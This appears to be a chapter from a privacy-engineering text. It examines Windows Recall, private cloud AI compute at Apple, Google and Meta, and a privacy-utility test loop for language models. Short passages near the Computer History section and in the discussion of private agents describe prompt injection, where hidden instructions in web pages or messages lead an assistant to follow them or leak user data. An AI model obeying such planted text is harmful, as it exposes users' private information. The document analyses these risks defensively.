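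Microsoft first treated privacy in Recall mainly as keeping the data on the user's own computer. In the redesign, it also required that only the signed-in user could open the data. Microsoft's staff and a contractor checked the second design before release, and outside researchers tested both designs. Recall was meant to be useful by helping users find things they had seen before, but Microsoft published no measure of how well it does this.

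### The first design

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* describes the problem as finding something "we know we have seen before on our PC". Someone who vaguely remembers a chart has to think of the right folder or website, or scroll through hundreds of emails. With Recall, they could find it by describing it or scrolling back through a timeline. Microsoft compared this to having a photographic memory.

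Recall reads the text in each picture, or snapshot, and saves it in a database. It also builds a semantic index, which turns text and images into lists of numbers so that items with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "holiday budget" can then find a spreadsheet that contains neither word. All of this runs on the computer itself, using an AI chip in a new class of machines called Copilot+ PCs. Microsoft promised that snapshots would stay on the machine and that users could pause Recall, delete snapshots and exclude particular apps and websites.

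Local storage keeps the record away from Microsoft and from anyone who breaks into Microsoft's servers, but it does not stop malicious software on the user's machine from reading it. Anyone drawing a LINDDUN data-flow diagram of Recall would have had to include the database and consider which programs could read it.

Kevin Beaumont, one of the researchers with early builds of Recall, found that it stored a huge amount of valuable information in a single file that malware could target (Willison, 2024). He tried an ordinary data-stealing program, and it got data out before Microsoft's security software stopped it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool to demonstrate that Recall's database was unencrypted, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.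 A June 2024 news report, *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*, adds that one user of a PC could read another's screenshots without administrator rights, and that Recall removed little or no sensitive information from them.

On 7 June, Microsoft announced changes to Recall in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and opening it would require Windows Hello, the sign-in system that uses a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Snapshots would stay encrypted until the user signed in, and Microsoft said it had also encrypted the search database. Six days later, it withdrew Recall from the general launch planned for 18 June and said that volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would get it first. ABC News also reported the delay in *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall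 feature on new Windows computers*.

Ordinary customers therefore never received the first design. Announcing the feature a month before its planned release gave outsiders time to find the problem, but Microsoft was fortunate that they looked, because their tests were not part of any verification gate the company had described.

The June update also contains Microsoft's evidence that Recall was useful. In internal testing, some people found web pages more easily than through their browser history, and others used Recall to review an online course or find a presentation. Some excluded their messaging apps from Recall. Microsoft gave no figures. It could have asked 100 people to find something they had seen two weeks earlier, with and without Recall, and compared the success rates and times. Without such a test, it is hard to judge how much any of the later protections reduced Recall's utility.

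### The redesign

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (27 September 2024) set out a much more thorough redesign. The table lists its main requirements. The drawbacks in the last column are partly inferred from how the mechanisms work, since Microsoft did not list them.

| Requirement | Mechanism | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Recall saves nothing unless the user turns it on | Someone who turns it on later cannot search the time before |
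| Encryption with hardware-held keys | Each snapshot has its own key, and a security chip (the Trusted Platform Module) ties the keys to the user's sign-in | If the chip fails, the history is probably lost |
| Processing in a secure enclave | Decryption, indexing and search run inside the enclave | Recall needs a PC that meets Microsoft's hardware security standard |
| Sign-in before each use | Windows Hello checks the user, and access expires after a time | The user must enrol a face or fingerprint and sign in repeatedly |
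| Filtering of sensitive content | Software tries to keep passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers out of the record | The history has gaps, some of which may hide what the user wants |
| Removability | The user can remove Recall through the Windows settings | Little, apart from losing the feature |

Digital Trends' *Microsoft outlines Recall security* points out that the last requirement was a change of position, because Microsoft had recently confirmed that users could not uninstall Recall. Microsoft also left Recall off managed work and school computers by default, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows Recall on Copilot+ PC*. An employer that adds it still cannot turn on snapshots for its staff, because each person has to opt in.

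The hardware requirement probably reduces utility more than the sign-ins do. The BL:UF cites a report by the news site GeekWire that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall in 2026. Microsoft could have supported more machines by processing snapshots in the cloud, but that would have broken its promise to keep snapshots on the PC.

The protections in the table also cover only the person who owns the computer. If Ann sends a friend a message about a diagnosis, and the friend uses Recall, the friend's PC may save a picture of the message. Ann has not opted in and cannot delete the picture. Under contextual integrity, Recall changes the conditions under which Ann shared the information, especially if she expected the message to disappear. The makers of the messaging app Signal and the web browser Brave have since added features that block Recall's snapshots, as Windows Central's *The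 vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* reports. These features help people like Ann only in those apps.

Microsoft's own security researchers spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in. An unnamed outside security company did its own review and attack tests, and Microsoft also assessed Recall against its six responsible-AI principles. The September post describes these checks but not their findings or what result would have stopped the release. Users had to trust Microsoft's account of the checks, whereas Apple designed its private cloud for AI so that outsiders could check some of its claims.

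Microsoft released the new version to volunteers on 22 November 2024, the day it published *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). General release followed in April 2025.

### How well the filter works

An ordinary user can test the filter more easily than any other part of the redesign. In August 2025, the technology news site The Register tried it on a Copilot+ laptop. According to The BL:UF's account, the filter stopped Recall from saving the details of a card the tester added on Microsoft's own shopping site, as well as a bank account's number and routing code. But Recall saved the bank's home page and the screens showing the account's balance and deposits.

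Microsoft's list covers passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers but not bank balances, so saving a balance need not count as a fault in the filter. Most people would still consider their balance private. Microsoft seems to have based the requirement on what software can recognise, such as a sixteen-digit number in a payment form, and that covers only part of what people want to keep private.

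Even for the items on the list, Microsoft promises only that the filter "helps reduce" how many Recall stores, which is too vague to test. A few trials on one laptop cannot establish the share it catches either. That share matters because the record keeps growing. Suppose a user sees 40 screens a day that show a password or card number, and the filter catches 99% of them. Over 250 working days, it would miss about 100 of the 10,000 screens, and a single one would be enough for a thief. If the user kept only the last month of history, about 8 missed screens would be on the PC at any time. Recall lets users set such a limit, but they can then no longer find anything older.

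A testable requirement would need to cap the share of sensitive screens that Recall may save, measured over many websites, apps and documents, and the share of harmless screens that it may discard.

### The 2026 dispute

On 6 March 2026, Hagenah reported a weakness in the redesigned Recall to Microsoft. Hagenah praised much of the new design and called the enclave "rock solid". But after the user signs in, Recall has to show them some decrypted data, and malicious software already running in their account can then reach it. The software does not need administrator rights, and Hagenah says it can obtain the entire history. According to The BL:UF, Beaumont confirmed the finding and saw no warnings from security software.

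Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, classed the behaviour as "not a vulnerability" and told Hagenah that it was within Recall's documented security design. Hagenah then published the finding. David Weston, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Security, told The Verge that the access was "consistent with intended protections and existing controls". His statement, quoted in PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again*, adds that time limits on each sign-in and limits on repeated requests reduce the harm malicious software can do. According to ChannelNews' *Microsoft Recall Criticised Again As New Tool Exposes Potential Data Risks*, Hagenah maintains that such software can get around both.

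The two sides largely agree about what happens on the computer but disagree about the threat model, which defines the attackers a system has to withstand and the access they already have. The redesign is meant to stop another user of the same PC, a thief who takes the machine, and even an administrator. The two sides dispute whether it also had to stop malicious software running with the user's own permissions.

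Microsoft has a reasonable case for saying no. Windows generally gives a program the same permissions as the user who starts it, so malware in Ann's account can already open her documents and take its own screenshots. Protecting Recall alone would not prevent either. Microsoft also disclosed in the September 2024 post that the part of Recall that displays results runs outside the enclave and is treated as untrusted in the design. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* takes Microsoft's side for similar reasons: Recall works as Microsoft described it, sends nothing to Microsoft, and stays off for anyone who is worried about it.

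But the same post mentions this attacker, saying that expiring access "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with a user's sign-in. It also says that only information the user requests leaves the enclave, so opening Recall to find a recipe should not release a year of messages. Hagenah argues that the protected area "ends too early".

Recall can also give malware more to steal. Malware on any PC can take the files it finds there and watch what the user does from then on. With Recall, it may also get pictures of screens from months before it arrived, including messages that both sender and recipient have since deleted. Pointing out that malware could already take screenshots therefore doesn't fully answer the concern.

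Microsoft is probably right that Hagenah did not break through the boundary it had drawn, but its post had led readers to expect protection beyond that boundary. The word "restricts" lets both sides claim to be right, since even a short delay restricts an attack. A quality-attribute scenario with a response measure would have forced a decision. Microsoft could have written either of these:

- After a sign-in, another program in the user's account can obtain only the snapshots that the user opens in that session.
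- Recall does not protect its history from malicious software running in the user's account.

By Hagenah's account, Recall fails the first test. It passes the second almost by definition, but users could then decide whether to accept it on those terms. To pass the first, Microsoft would have to protect the display program much better or release only a few snapshots per sign-in. Limiting snapshots would annoy users scrolling through a long timeline, which was part of the utility Microsoft advertised.

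Hagenah also reported that malicious software could read some recent screenshots and descriptive data, and delete the whole history, without any Windows Hello sign-in. This is harder to defend as part of the design. If the report is correct, Recall contradicts the September post's plain claim that snapshots are available only after the user authenticates. Weston's statement does not address this separately.

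The University of Pennsylvania's information security office told its administrators to disable Recall, calling the risk "substantial and unacceptable", according to The BL:UF.

### Context Vault and Computer History

In October 2026, the site Windows Latest found an unlisted entry in Microsoft's app store for a different kind of memory app that Microsoft was testing, code-named Project Pantheon and currently called Context Vault. Microsoft has not announced the app, so its features could change or never appear. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes an app that people have to install themselves and that takes no automatic screenshots.

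The user chooses what to save, such as a web page, a document, copied text or a recording, and can later search the collection by asking questions. This is data minimisation at the point of collection. A bank balance or a friend's message is saved only if the user saves it, so the system relies much less on a filter.

Context Vault is also a weaker answer to the original problem. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, notes that users have to remember to save anything they may want later. People often search for things because they did not realise at the time that they would need them. A fair test of utility would include those searches, and Context Vault would probably do badly on them.

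It is also not clearly more private for the items that people do save. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) reports that the test version uses AI models in the cloud and that outside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can connect to the saved material. Using cloud models lets it run on ordinary PCs, but some data may leave the machine. Microsoft is reportedly considering encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them.

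Huculak had reported in January that Microsoft was rethinking Recall because, according to unnamed sources, it had not delivered the intended experience. This is weak evidence about Recall's utility, but there is little other evidence. Huculak found no sign that Context Vault will replace Recall.

OpenAI had meanwhile launched Computer History, which resembles Recall more closely. It was announced on 13 August 2026 for the ChatGPT app on Macs. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that it can help ChatGPT find earlier work in apps and websites. A user can ask what they were doing before lunch, or have ChatGPT automate a task they keep repeating. Computer History replaced Chronicle, an experimental feature that used screenshots. The new version records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps, according to 9to5Mac.

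| | Recall | Context Vault (test version) | Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Pictures of the screen | Items the user selects | Clicks, typing and app switches |
| Where the AI processing happens | On the PC | In the cloud, at least partly | Partly on OpenAI's servers |
| Protection for the saved record | Encryption, enclave and sign-in | Not confirmed | Unencrypted text files |
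| What the user may fail to find | Anything filtered out or excluded | Anything not saved at the time | Probably things the user only looked at |

Like the redesigned Recall, Computer History is off by default, and users can exclude apps, pause recording or delete the history. In companies, an administrator has to allow the feature before an employee can turn it on (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*). Leaving out screenshots may not make the record less sensitive, because a log of typing could include a sentence the user deleted before sending.

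WinFuture's *ChatGPT macht auf Windows Recall* (2026) reports that OpenAI processes the recorded events on its own servers and deletes them within 48 hours. At launch, OpenAI did not offer the feature in the European Union, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, for legal reasons. Developers have warned that ChatGPT could pick up a website's hidden instructions from the record and follow them.

The history is stored on the Mac as unencrypted text, which is close to what researchers criticised in Recall's first design. Another program on the Mac could in principle read it at any time, without waiting for the user to sign in. OpenAI does at least warn users about this, as TweakTown's *ChatGPT can now build a timeline of everything you do* notes, so they can consider it before turning the feature on.

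## Private cloud computing for AI: Apple's design and its successors

Phones have even less room for large AI models than the PCs that run Recall, so in June 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a group of servers that run larger models for iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple aimed to protect a request on these servers almost as well as on the phone itself. Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, in April 2025, and Google announced another, Private AI Compute, that November.

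These systems provide examples of requirements, design and verification, and now of some operational problems. All three companies define privacy to mean roughly that only the user can read a request and its answer, and that the servers keep neither. Utility has no comparable definition. *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced Apple's system, describes its purpose as handling requests too complex for a phone, but none of the formal requirements sets a target for the quality or speed of the answers. The companies' own staff, auditors they hired and independent researchers have all checked the privacy claims.

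### Why encryption alone is not enough

A server has to decrypt a letter before a language model can summarise it, whereas a messaging service can pass on an encrypted message without reading it. Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute on encrypted data, but it is still far too slow for this. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), security consultants at NCC Group, estimate in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that modern AI takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks such methods can manage. Trail of Bits, another security company, also concluded in *PCC* (2024), an early outside assessment, that Apple needed access to unencrypted data, and it called Apple's design exceptional.

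On an ordinary server, administrators can log in during an outage and copy decrypted data, and a new software version may start recording requests by mistake. Apple gives the example of a load balancer, which distributes work among servers, recording thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. The operator may promise not to keep this data, but outsiders cannot check.

### Apple's five requirements

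Apple wrote five requirements for PCC and designed the hardware and software around them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | Servers use personal data only to answer the request, then keep none of it | The server deletes the data after answering; new random disk keys at every restart make any leftover files unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, instead of staff policy | The phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it; those servers run only code that Apple has signed |
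| No privileged runtime access | Administrators can't get around the protections, even in an emergency | The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logs |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pick out one user without attacking the whole system | An outside relay hides the user's internet address; credentials are anonymous; only a few servers can read each request |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it | Remote attestation, a public log and published software images |

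These are very good requirements compared with "respect privacy rights". A researcher can check whether the software includes a remote login. The first requirement is harder to verify because Apple promises that personal data will "never" be available to anyone else, which no number of passed tests can prove.

### One request, from phone to server and back

Suppose Ann asks an iPhone to summarise a long hospital letter, and the phone passes the job to PCC.

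1. The phone prepares the request and some routing information, such as which model it needs. The routing information leaves out Ann's identity. It includes a single-use credential made with a blind signature, which lets Apple confirm that the credential is valid without being able to tell whose phone received it.
2. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates. The relay removes the phone's internet address.
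3. Apple's load balancer suggests a few servers that are likely to be free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer Ann towards a particular machine.
4. The phone checks each server by remote attestation. The server sends a signed list of measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of the software it is running. Changing the software changes its fingerprint.
5. The phone checks that Apple has certified the server's hardware key and that the fingerprints match a release in a public log. It then encrypts the letter so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
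6. One of them decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary in encrypted form and deletes the data.

The log in step 5 is append-only, so Apple can't remove an entry without detection. If Apple built a special version of the software that copied Ann's letters, her phone wouldn't use it unless Apple also put that version's fingerprint in the log. Researchers could then ask what the version was for. The log makes secret misconduct much riskier for Apple, but not impossible.

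Encrypting each request for only a few servers limits the damage from a compromised one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 servers and the phone encrypts each request for 10 of them, chosen evenly. One compromised server could then read at most 1 request in 1,000. If Ann sent 1,000 requests, the chance that it could read at least one would still be up to 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The attacker couldn't choose Ann beforehand, but could easily tell whose letter it was, since a hospital letter has the patient's name at the top. Anderson and colleagues make the same point about Google's system and see no way to avoid the problem.

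### What outsiders can check

Apple committed to publishing the software image of every production version of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), along with some of the security-critical source code. Researchers can run a slightly modified copy of a PCC server on a Mac and try to break its security, and Apple pays for important findings.

Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a serious flaw this way. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the program that prepares a server at start-up did not properly check where it was putting downloaded files, so an attacker who controlled its configuration could write files with the highest system privileges. One function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty in the published source code. Selmanaj used the flaw to send operating data about AI requests to another machine. Apple paid a $150,000 bounty,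 which Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private Cloud Compute* (2026) also reports.

This is fairly strong evidence that Apple's transparency is useful, because an outsider used the tools Apple had supplied to find the fault. Attestation can prove which program is running, but someone still has to check that program for faults. The faulty program here was part of the software Apple had approved, so its fingerprint would have matched the log.

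Inspection can also be delayed, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days after a version enters the log to publish the image. Until then, researchers may have only a fingerprint, which shows that a new version exists but not what it does.

As with other enclaves, users have to trust the maker of the hardware. Apple designs the chips, photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, and issues the certificates that phones accept. An outside observer monitors part of this process. Each quarter, Apple also publishes an independent auditor's report on how it prepared and protected the servers over the previous 12 months. Apple (2026), the report for the year to April 2026, covers security, processing integrity and confidentiality. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services. Apple writes the software on the phone that performs all the checks, so Ann has to trust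 that software too.

Another weakness is side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing or the amount of data sent. Anderson and colleagues found that an observer of Google's system could work out the length of an encrypted request and its answer, because the system didn't add filler to disguise it. The time of a request can also reveal information, for instance if a phone always sends a summary request just after a call ends. Length or timing alone usually reveals little, but an attacker who already suspects what a user is asking may be able to confirm it.

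### Google's and Meta's versions

On Google's Pixel phones, Private AI Compute helps Magic Cue make more timely suggestions and lets the Recorder app summarise transcripts in more languages, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists protections that resemble Apple's, including outside relays, anonymous tokens and no remote login on the AI chips.

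The main difference is that Ann's phone would rely on Google's internal systems to check the servers. According to the auditors, the phone would encrypt a request with a public key that Google had built into the phone's software. An internal Google service holds the matching private key and lets a server use it only after Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, has checked the server's attestation.

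Anderson and colleagues conclude that this gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose the data. They consider this unavoidable because Google makes the AI chips. Public evidence of what each server runs would not remove this risk, but it would make a decision to expose the data harder to hide. Google had not yet provided that evidence in November 2025. It published fingerprints of its software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later versions, partly to address the threat of "undiscoverable modification".

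Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages, suggests wording and can now also power conversations with AI. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) sets out requirements very close to Apple's. The phone itself checks the server's attestation against a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company, which makes it harder for Meta to alter the record. However, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper last updated in October 2026, calls it a "simple log" without the tree of linked fingerprints that many transparency logs use.

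Meta makes its programs available to "eligible researchers" but keeps the AI models and system prompts (standing instructions for how a model should behave) private. The log can show that a server is using a registered prompt, but not the prompt's contents.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple chips; since 2026 also Intel and NVIDIA chips at Google | Google's own AI chips, with enclaves on ordinary processors | AMD processors and NVIDIA AI chips |
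| What the phone checks | The server's attestation, against Apple's log | A Google key that only approved servers can use | The server's attestation, against Cloudflare's log |
| What outsiders can inspect | Software images and some source code | In late 2025, only software fingerprints | Programs, but not models or system prompts |
| Hired auditors | Quarterly audit of server preparation | NCC Group, 100 person-days | NCC Group, 115 person-days; Trail of Bits, 12 weeks |

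### What the audits found

NCC Group's most notable finding on Google was that, despite the relay that hides users' addresses, an attacker might sometimes be able to work out who had sent a request by comparing the times of different events. Google replied that so many people use the system at once that matching these events is difficult, and NCC Group rated the flaw hard to exploit. The auditors also found ways to overload parts of the system, which would affect its availability more than its privacy.

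The audit left out the phone apps and the AMD-based platform on which the enclaves run. The auditors also had no access to test what happens after a crash, so they watched over a shared screen while Google's staff crashed the programs. They saw no copy of the server's memory, which was the right result, but the crash tool displayed the program's error messages. Google said its software strips user data from those messages, but the auditors couldn't confirm that independently.

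Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues in WhatsApp's system, 8 of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several. The server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint of its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run extra code while its attestation still looked valid. The attestation also had no proof of freshness, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have reused its old attestation indefinitely, and phones would have trusted the attacker's own machine.

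Meta fixed both before launch, the second by including a random number from the phone in every attestation. In all, it fixed 16 issues completely and 4 partly, and chose not to fix 8 minor ones. Without this review, Meta might well have launched a system whose servers passed all of the phone's checks while an insider read people's messages. A team whose only privacy requirement is "use a secure enclave with remote attestation" could easily make the same mistakes.

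NCC Group reviewed the message-summary feature separately. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* reports that NCC Group found strong privacy protection but warned of critical dependencies. NCC Group (2025) describes its review as a best effort within a fixed time and adds that even a longer one could not have been exhaustive.

Smaller companies also advertise private AI services. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, checked one and found that its gateway assembled part of its code at start-up, so the attestation did not identify exactly what was running. The attestation also did not cover the model or the software serving it. Bednar still considered this substantially more evidence than usual, though less than the phrase "private inference" suggests.

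### Apple moves into Google's data centres

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that its most demanding AI tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, would run on Google Cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple also used technology from Google's Gemini models to build its new models. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) describe the serving platform as joint work by Apple and Google.

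The five requirements stayed the same, but Apple had to meet them on machines it neither made nor housed. Apple keeps a tamper-evident list of all the Google hardware in the system, and it alone approves the software. The attestation depends on at least two independent manufacturers wherever a compromised component could leak user data, so stealing one manufacturer's keys should not be enough to fake the attestation.

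Those precautions matter because researchers have broken some of the hardware protections. Trail of Bits refers to recently published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's enclave technology. These attacks require access to the machine itself, which most criminals lack but some data-centre staff have. Meta also acknowledges that AMD's technology is not meant to stop some side-channel attacks, and that the NVIDIA chips Meta uses encrypt neither their own memory nor the fast links between them. Meta argues that the links are too fast to tap easily and that nobody sells equipment for doing so. This argument is reasonable, but the difficulty of tapping a link is weaker protection than encryption.

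Apple said in June that the Google-based servers would move gradually towards the full set of protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the Google-based deployment was still a preview, that Apple's own servers continued to run alongside it, and that the companies had not disclosed which Google regions were involved. Apple planned to publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme later in the year. During a gradual rollout like this, a user's protection depends partly on which servers handle the request and how complete the rollout is.

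### What verifiable privacy costs

Engineers notice the loss of ordinary debugging first. Suppose WhatsApp's summaries of Polish messages became nonsensical. On an ordinary service, an engineer would read a few of the failed requests. In Private Processing, only log messages that fit a pre-approved pattern can leave the server, so the engineer may see errors increase without seeing any of the text. The engineer then has to recreate the fault with invented messages. Meta admits that observing a system can conflict with keeping its data confidential. It also limits how often engineers can run some diagnostic commands, since enough harmless-looking measurements could together reveal something about users.

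Statelessness increases the computation needed for long conversations. A server normally saves some of its calculations so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for every reply. Meta deletes them after each request, and the phone sends the full history again with the next one. If each of 20 turns adds 200 tokens, the server reads 42,000 tokens in total instead of 4,000.

The relay and the attestation checks also take time. To reduce the delay, Meta uses a version of the relay protocol that needs fewer exchanges, and for some features the phone now connects directly to the chosen server after the anonymous set-up. A direct connection can reveal the user's IP address to Meta, so these features trade some privacy for speed, although the system was designed to avoid such a trade-off. Meta then relies on random server selection and retry limits to stop anyone from steering a particular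 user to a particular machine.

Personalisation also suffers because Apple keeps much of Siri's information about a person on that person's devices. *Siri AI context* (2026), a developer's blog post, says this comes at the expense of speed and access from anywhere, and that Siri can't really have a web version as a result. For comparison, when the developer asked ChatGPT whether a shop sold a certain medicine, the answer included a map, because ChatGPT had information about a trip, and a health tip based on an earlier conversation about an X-ray. Some people would find that helpful and others alarming.

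Users also have less choice of model. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes Apple's top cloud model as custom-built for its hardware. Because Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, Ann can't send the hospital letter to a rival's better model under the same protection. If a report by AI CERTs is right, Meta has moved its system to a newer model, Muse Spark, since May 2026, but its users can't choose the model themselves.

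Protecting privacy can also reduce availability. If a server's AI chip fails its checks, Meta's software shuts the server down. If someone finds a vulnerability in the hardware protection that the manufacturer can't fix soon, Meta says it will consider switching off Private Processing and the features that depend on it. A company that takes its privacy requirement seriously has to be willing to do this, even though users lose those features.

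### Whether architecture removes the conflict

Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, argue that AI offers a chance to align privacy with profit, which the advertising business mostly did not offer. They want companies to build purpose limits into their systems, such as rules for which data an AI agent may retrieve and when the user must confirm an action. Their position is close to the "full functionality" view of privacy.

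PCC gives that view considerable support. Before it, Ann had to choose between a weaker summary from the phone and a better one from a server whose operator could read the letter. PCC offers the better summary with far less exposure. Most people would hardly notice the drawbacks described above when summarising a letter.

The privacy argument for these servers is weaker when the AI also has to act on its answer. In *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green imagines an assistant that arranges a business dinner for six. It reads private messages to find out who is free and who has an allergy, then asks a search engine for a suitable restaurant. Even if the private servers work perfectly, the assistant can still send the search engine thirty facts about the guests. Someone could also send the user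 a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant reveal more.

A commenter on the post disputes that Siri works this way and claims, citing no sources, that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet and use an index of web information that Apple maintains. If so, Siri would avoid much of the leak Green describes, but the commenter admits that this makes it harder to see how Siri would book the table.

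When a question needs current information, the model in Meta's system writes a web search query and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and shows the user what it sent. But 500 characters are enough for a name, a diagnosis and a phone number. In the same paper's threat analysis, Meta says that hidden instructions can't expose data to outsiders because features built on the system share data with nobody else. That can't be quite right for a feature with web search, and in the paper's section on search, Meta gives the risk of such instructions as one reason for limiting the number of queries.

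The secrecy of Meta's system prompts also matters more here. Green argues that a helpful agent differs from an advertising bot or a government spy mainly in its prompt. Outside researchers can verify the program that carries out a prompt, but they have to trust Meta about the prompt's contents. Meta lets users turn off web search. The assistant then sends no queries, but it can't provide recent information such as last night's football score.

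## Testing privacy and utility together before release: SIED and LLM-CEG

Google and Meta hired auditors to look for privacy faults in their private servers, but those audits did not grade the servers' answers. A team deciding whether to release a system needs privacy and utility results for the same version. Kato Mivule, a computer scientist at Bowie State University in Maryland, proposed a procedure for testing both in data sets in 2013 and extended it to language models in April 2026.

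The extension is a verification gate with two thresholds. To pass, a model must still predict text well, and an attacker must be able to do little better than guess whether a record was in its training data. Mivule trained the test models and ran both checks. The published results are detailed enough for a reader to check those models against the thresholds again, and none of them meets both.

### The SIED framework

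SIED stands for specification, implementation, evaluation and dissemination. Mivule (2013), in *SIED, a Data Privacy Engineering Framework*, uses these four phases to organise the work of publishing a sensitive data set:

- **Specification:** engineers ask the client which laws and policies apply, which attributes could identify people, what threats exist and how useful the published data must be.
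- **Implementation:** they choose privacy algorithms that suit the data and apply them.
- **Evaluation:** they compare the original and protected data statistically, test whether a machine-learning classifier still works on the protected version, and settle the trade-offs.
- **Dissemination:** they publish individual records, summary tables or only the answers to queries, depending on what the client needs.

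The engineers also document each phase, so the project ends with a complete record of its decisions. The framework is only an outline, with no thresholds or worked example. It also leaves the trade-offs to the evaluation phase, when the team already knows how much accuracy it would lose at each level of privacy. The Census Bureau had this information when it raised its privacy budget.

### The LLM-CEG loop

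*LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) applies the same four phases to language models and calls the result LLM-SIED. The specification now includes a target ε and a minimum utility. In the implementation phase, the team removes duplicates, filters the data and fine-tunes the model with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence and adds noise. Finally, the team releases the model with a privacy audit report that states ε, δ, the attack results and the utility scores.

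The evaluation phase is a loop called LLM-CEG. (CEG stands for "classification error gauge", after the classifier test for data sets.) It works as follows:

1. The team chooses a starting ε, a privacy threshold and a utility threshold.
2. It fine-tunes the model with DP-SGD at that ε.
3. It runs a membership inference attack and calculates the attacker's advantage, which is the attack's accuracy minus 50%.
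4. If the advantage is above the privacy threshold, the team lowers ε and goes back to step 2.
5. Otherwise it measures utility, by perplexity or by accuracy on a task. If utility is too low, it raises ε and trains again.
6. When the model meets both thresholds, the team publishes it.

LLM-CEG is more specific than SMART+: it names an attack, requires a passing score and has a step for conflicts between privacy and accuracy.

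### The experiment

Mivule tested the loop on DistilGPT-2, a small language model with 82 million parameters, using an ordinary computer without a graphics chip. A program generated 500 fictional patient records with names, ages, diagnoses, medications, salaries and social security numbers. Mivule trained the model on 300 of them, called "members", and held out the other 200.

Mivule trained four versions of the model, each for ten passes over the 300 records. One was trained normally and the other three with DP-SGD at ε = 8, 2 and 0.5, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The attack classified a record as part of the training set if the model's loss on it was low. To measure utility, Mivule computed each version's perplexity (e^loss, so lower is better) on 50 general sentences with no medical content.

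| | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier | – | 0.69 | 1.32 | 3.91 |
| Training loss in the last pass | 0.15 | 1.04 | 2.79 | 6.08 |
| Gap in loss between non-members and members | 0.300 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Attack accuracy | 85.8% | 60.2% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| Attacker's advantage | 0.358 | 0.102 | 0.104 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.876 | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.513 |
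| Perplexity on general sentences | 179.9 | 119.6 | 121.3 | 122.0 |

AUROC is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher membership score than a random non-member, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

Mivule concludes that DP-SGD cut the attacker's advantage by 71.5% and improved utility by 47–50%, and that ε = 8 is the best setting. Mivule suggests that the normal model overfitted to 300 similar sentences and lost some of its general ability, while the noise in DP-SGD prevented this. Mivule calls this finding preliminary.

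### The private models did not pass

An attacker who ignores the model and always answers "member" gets 300 of the 500 records right, or 60%. The attacks on the three private models got 301, 302 and 303 right. Their reported advantage is their accuracy minus 50%, which makes sense only if half the records are members, so nearly all of it comes from the mix of records in the test.

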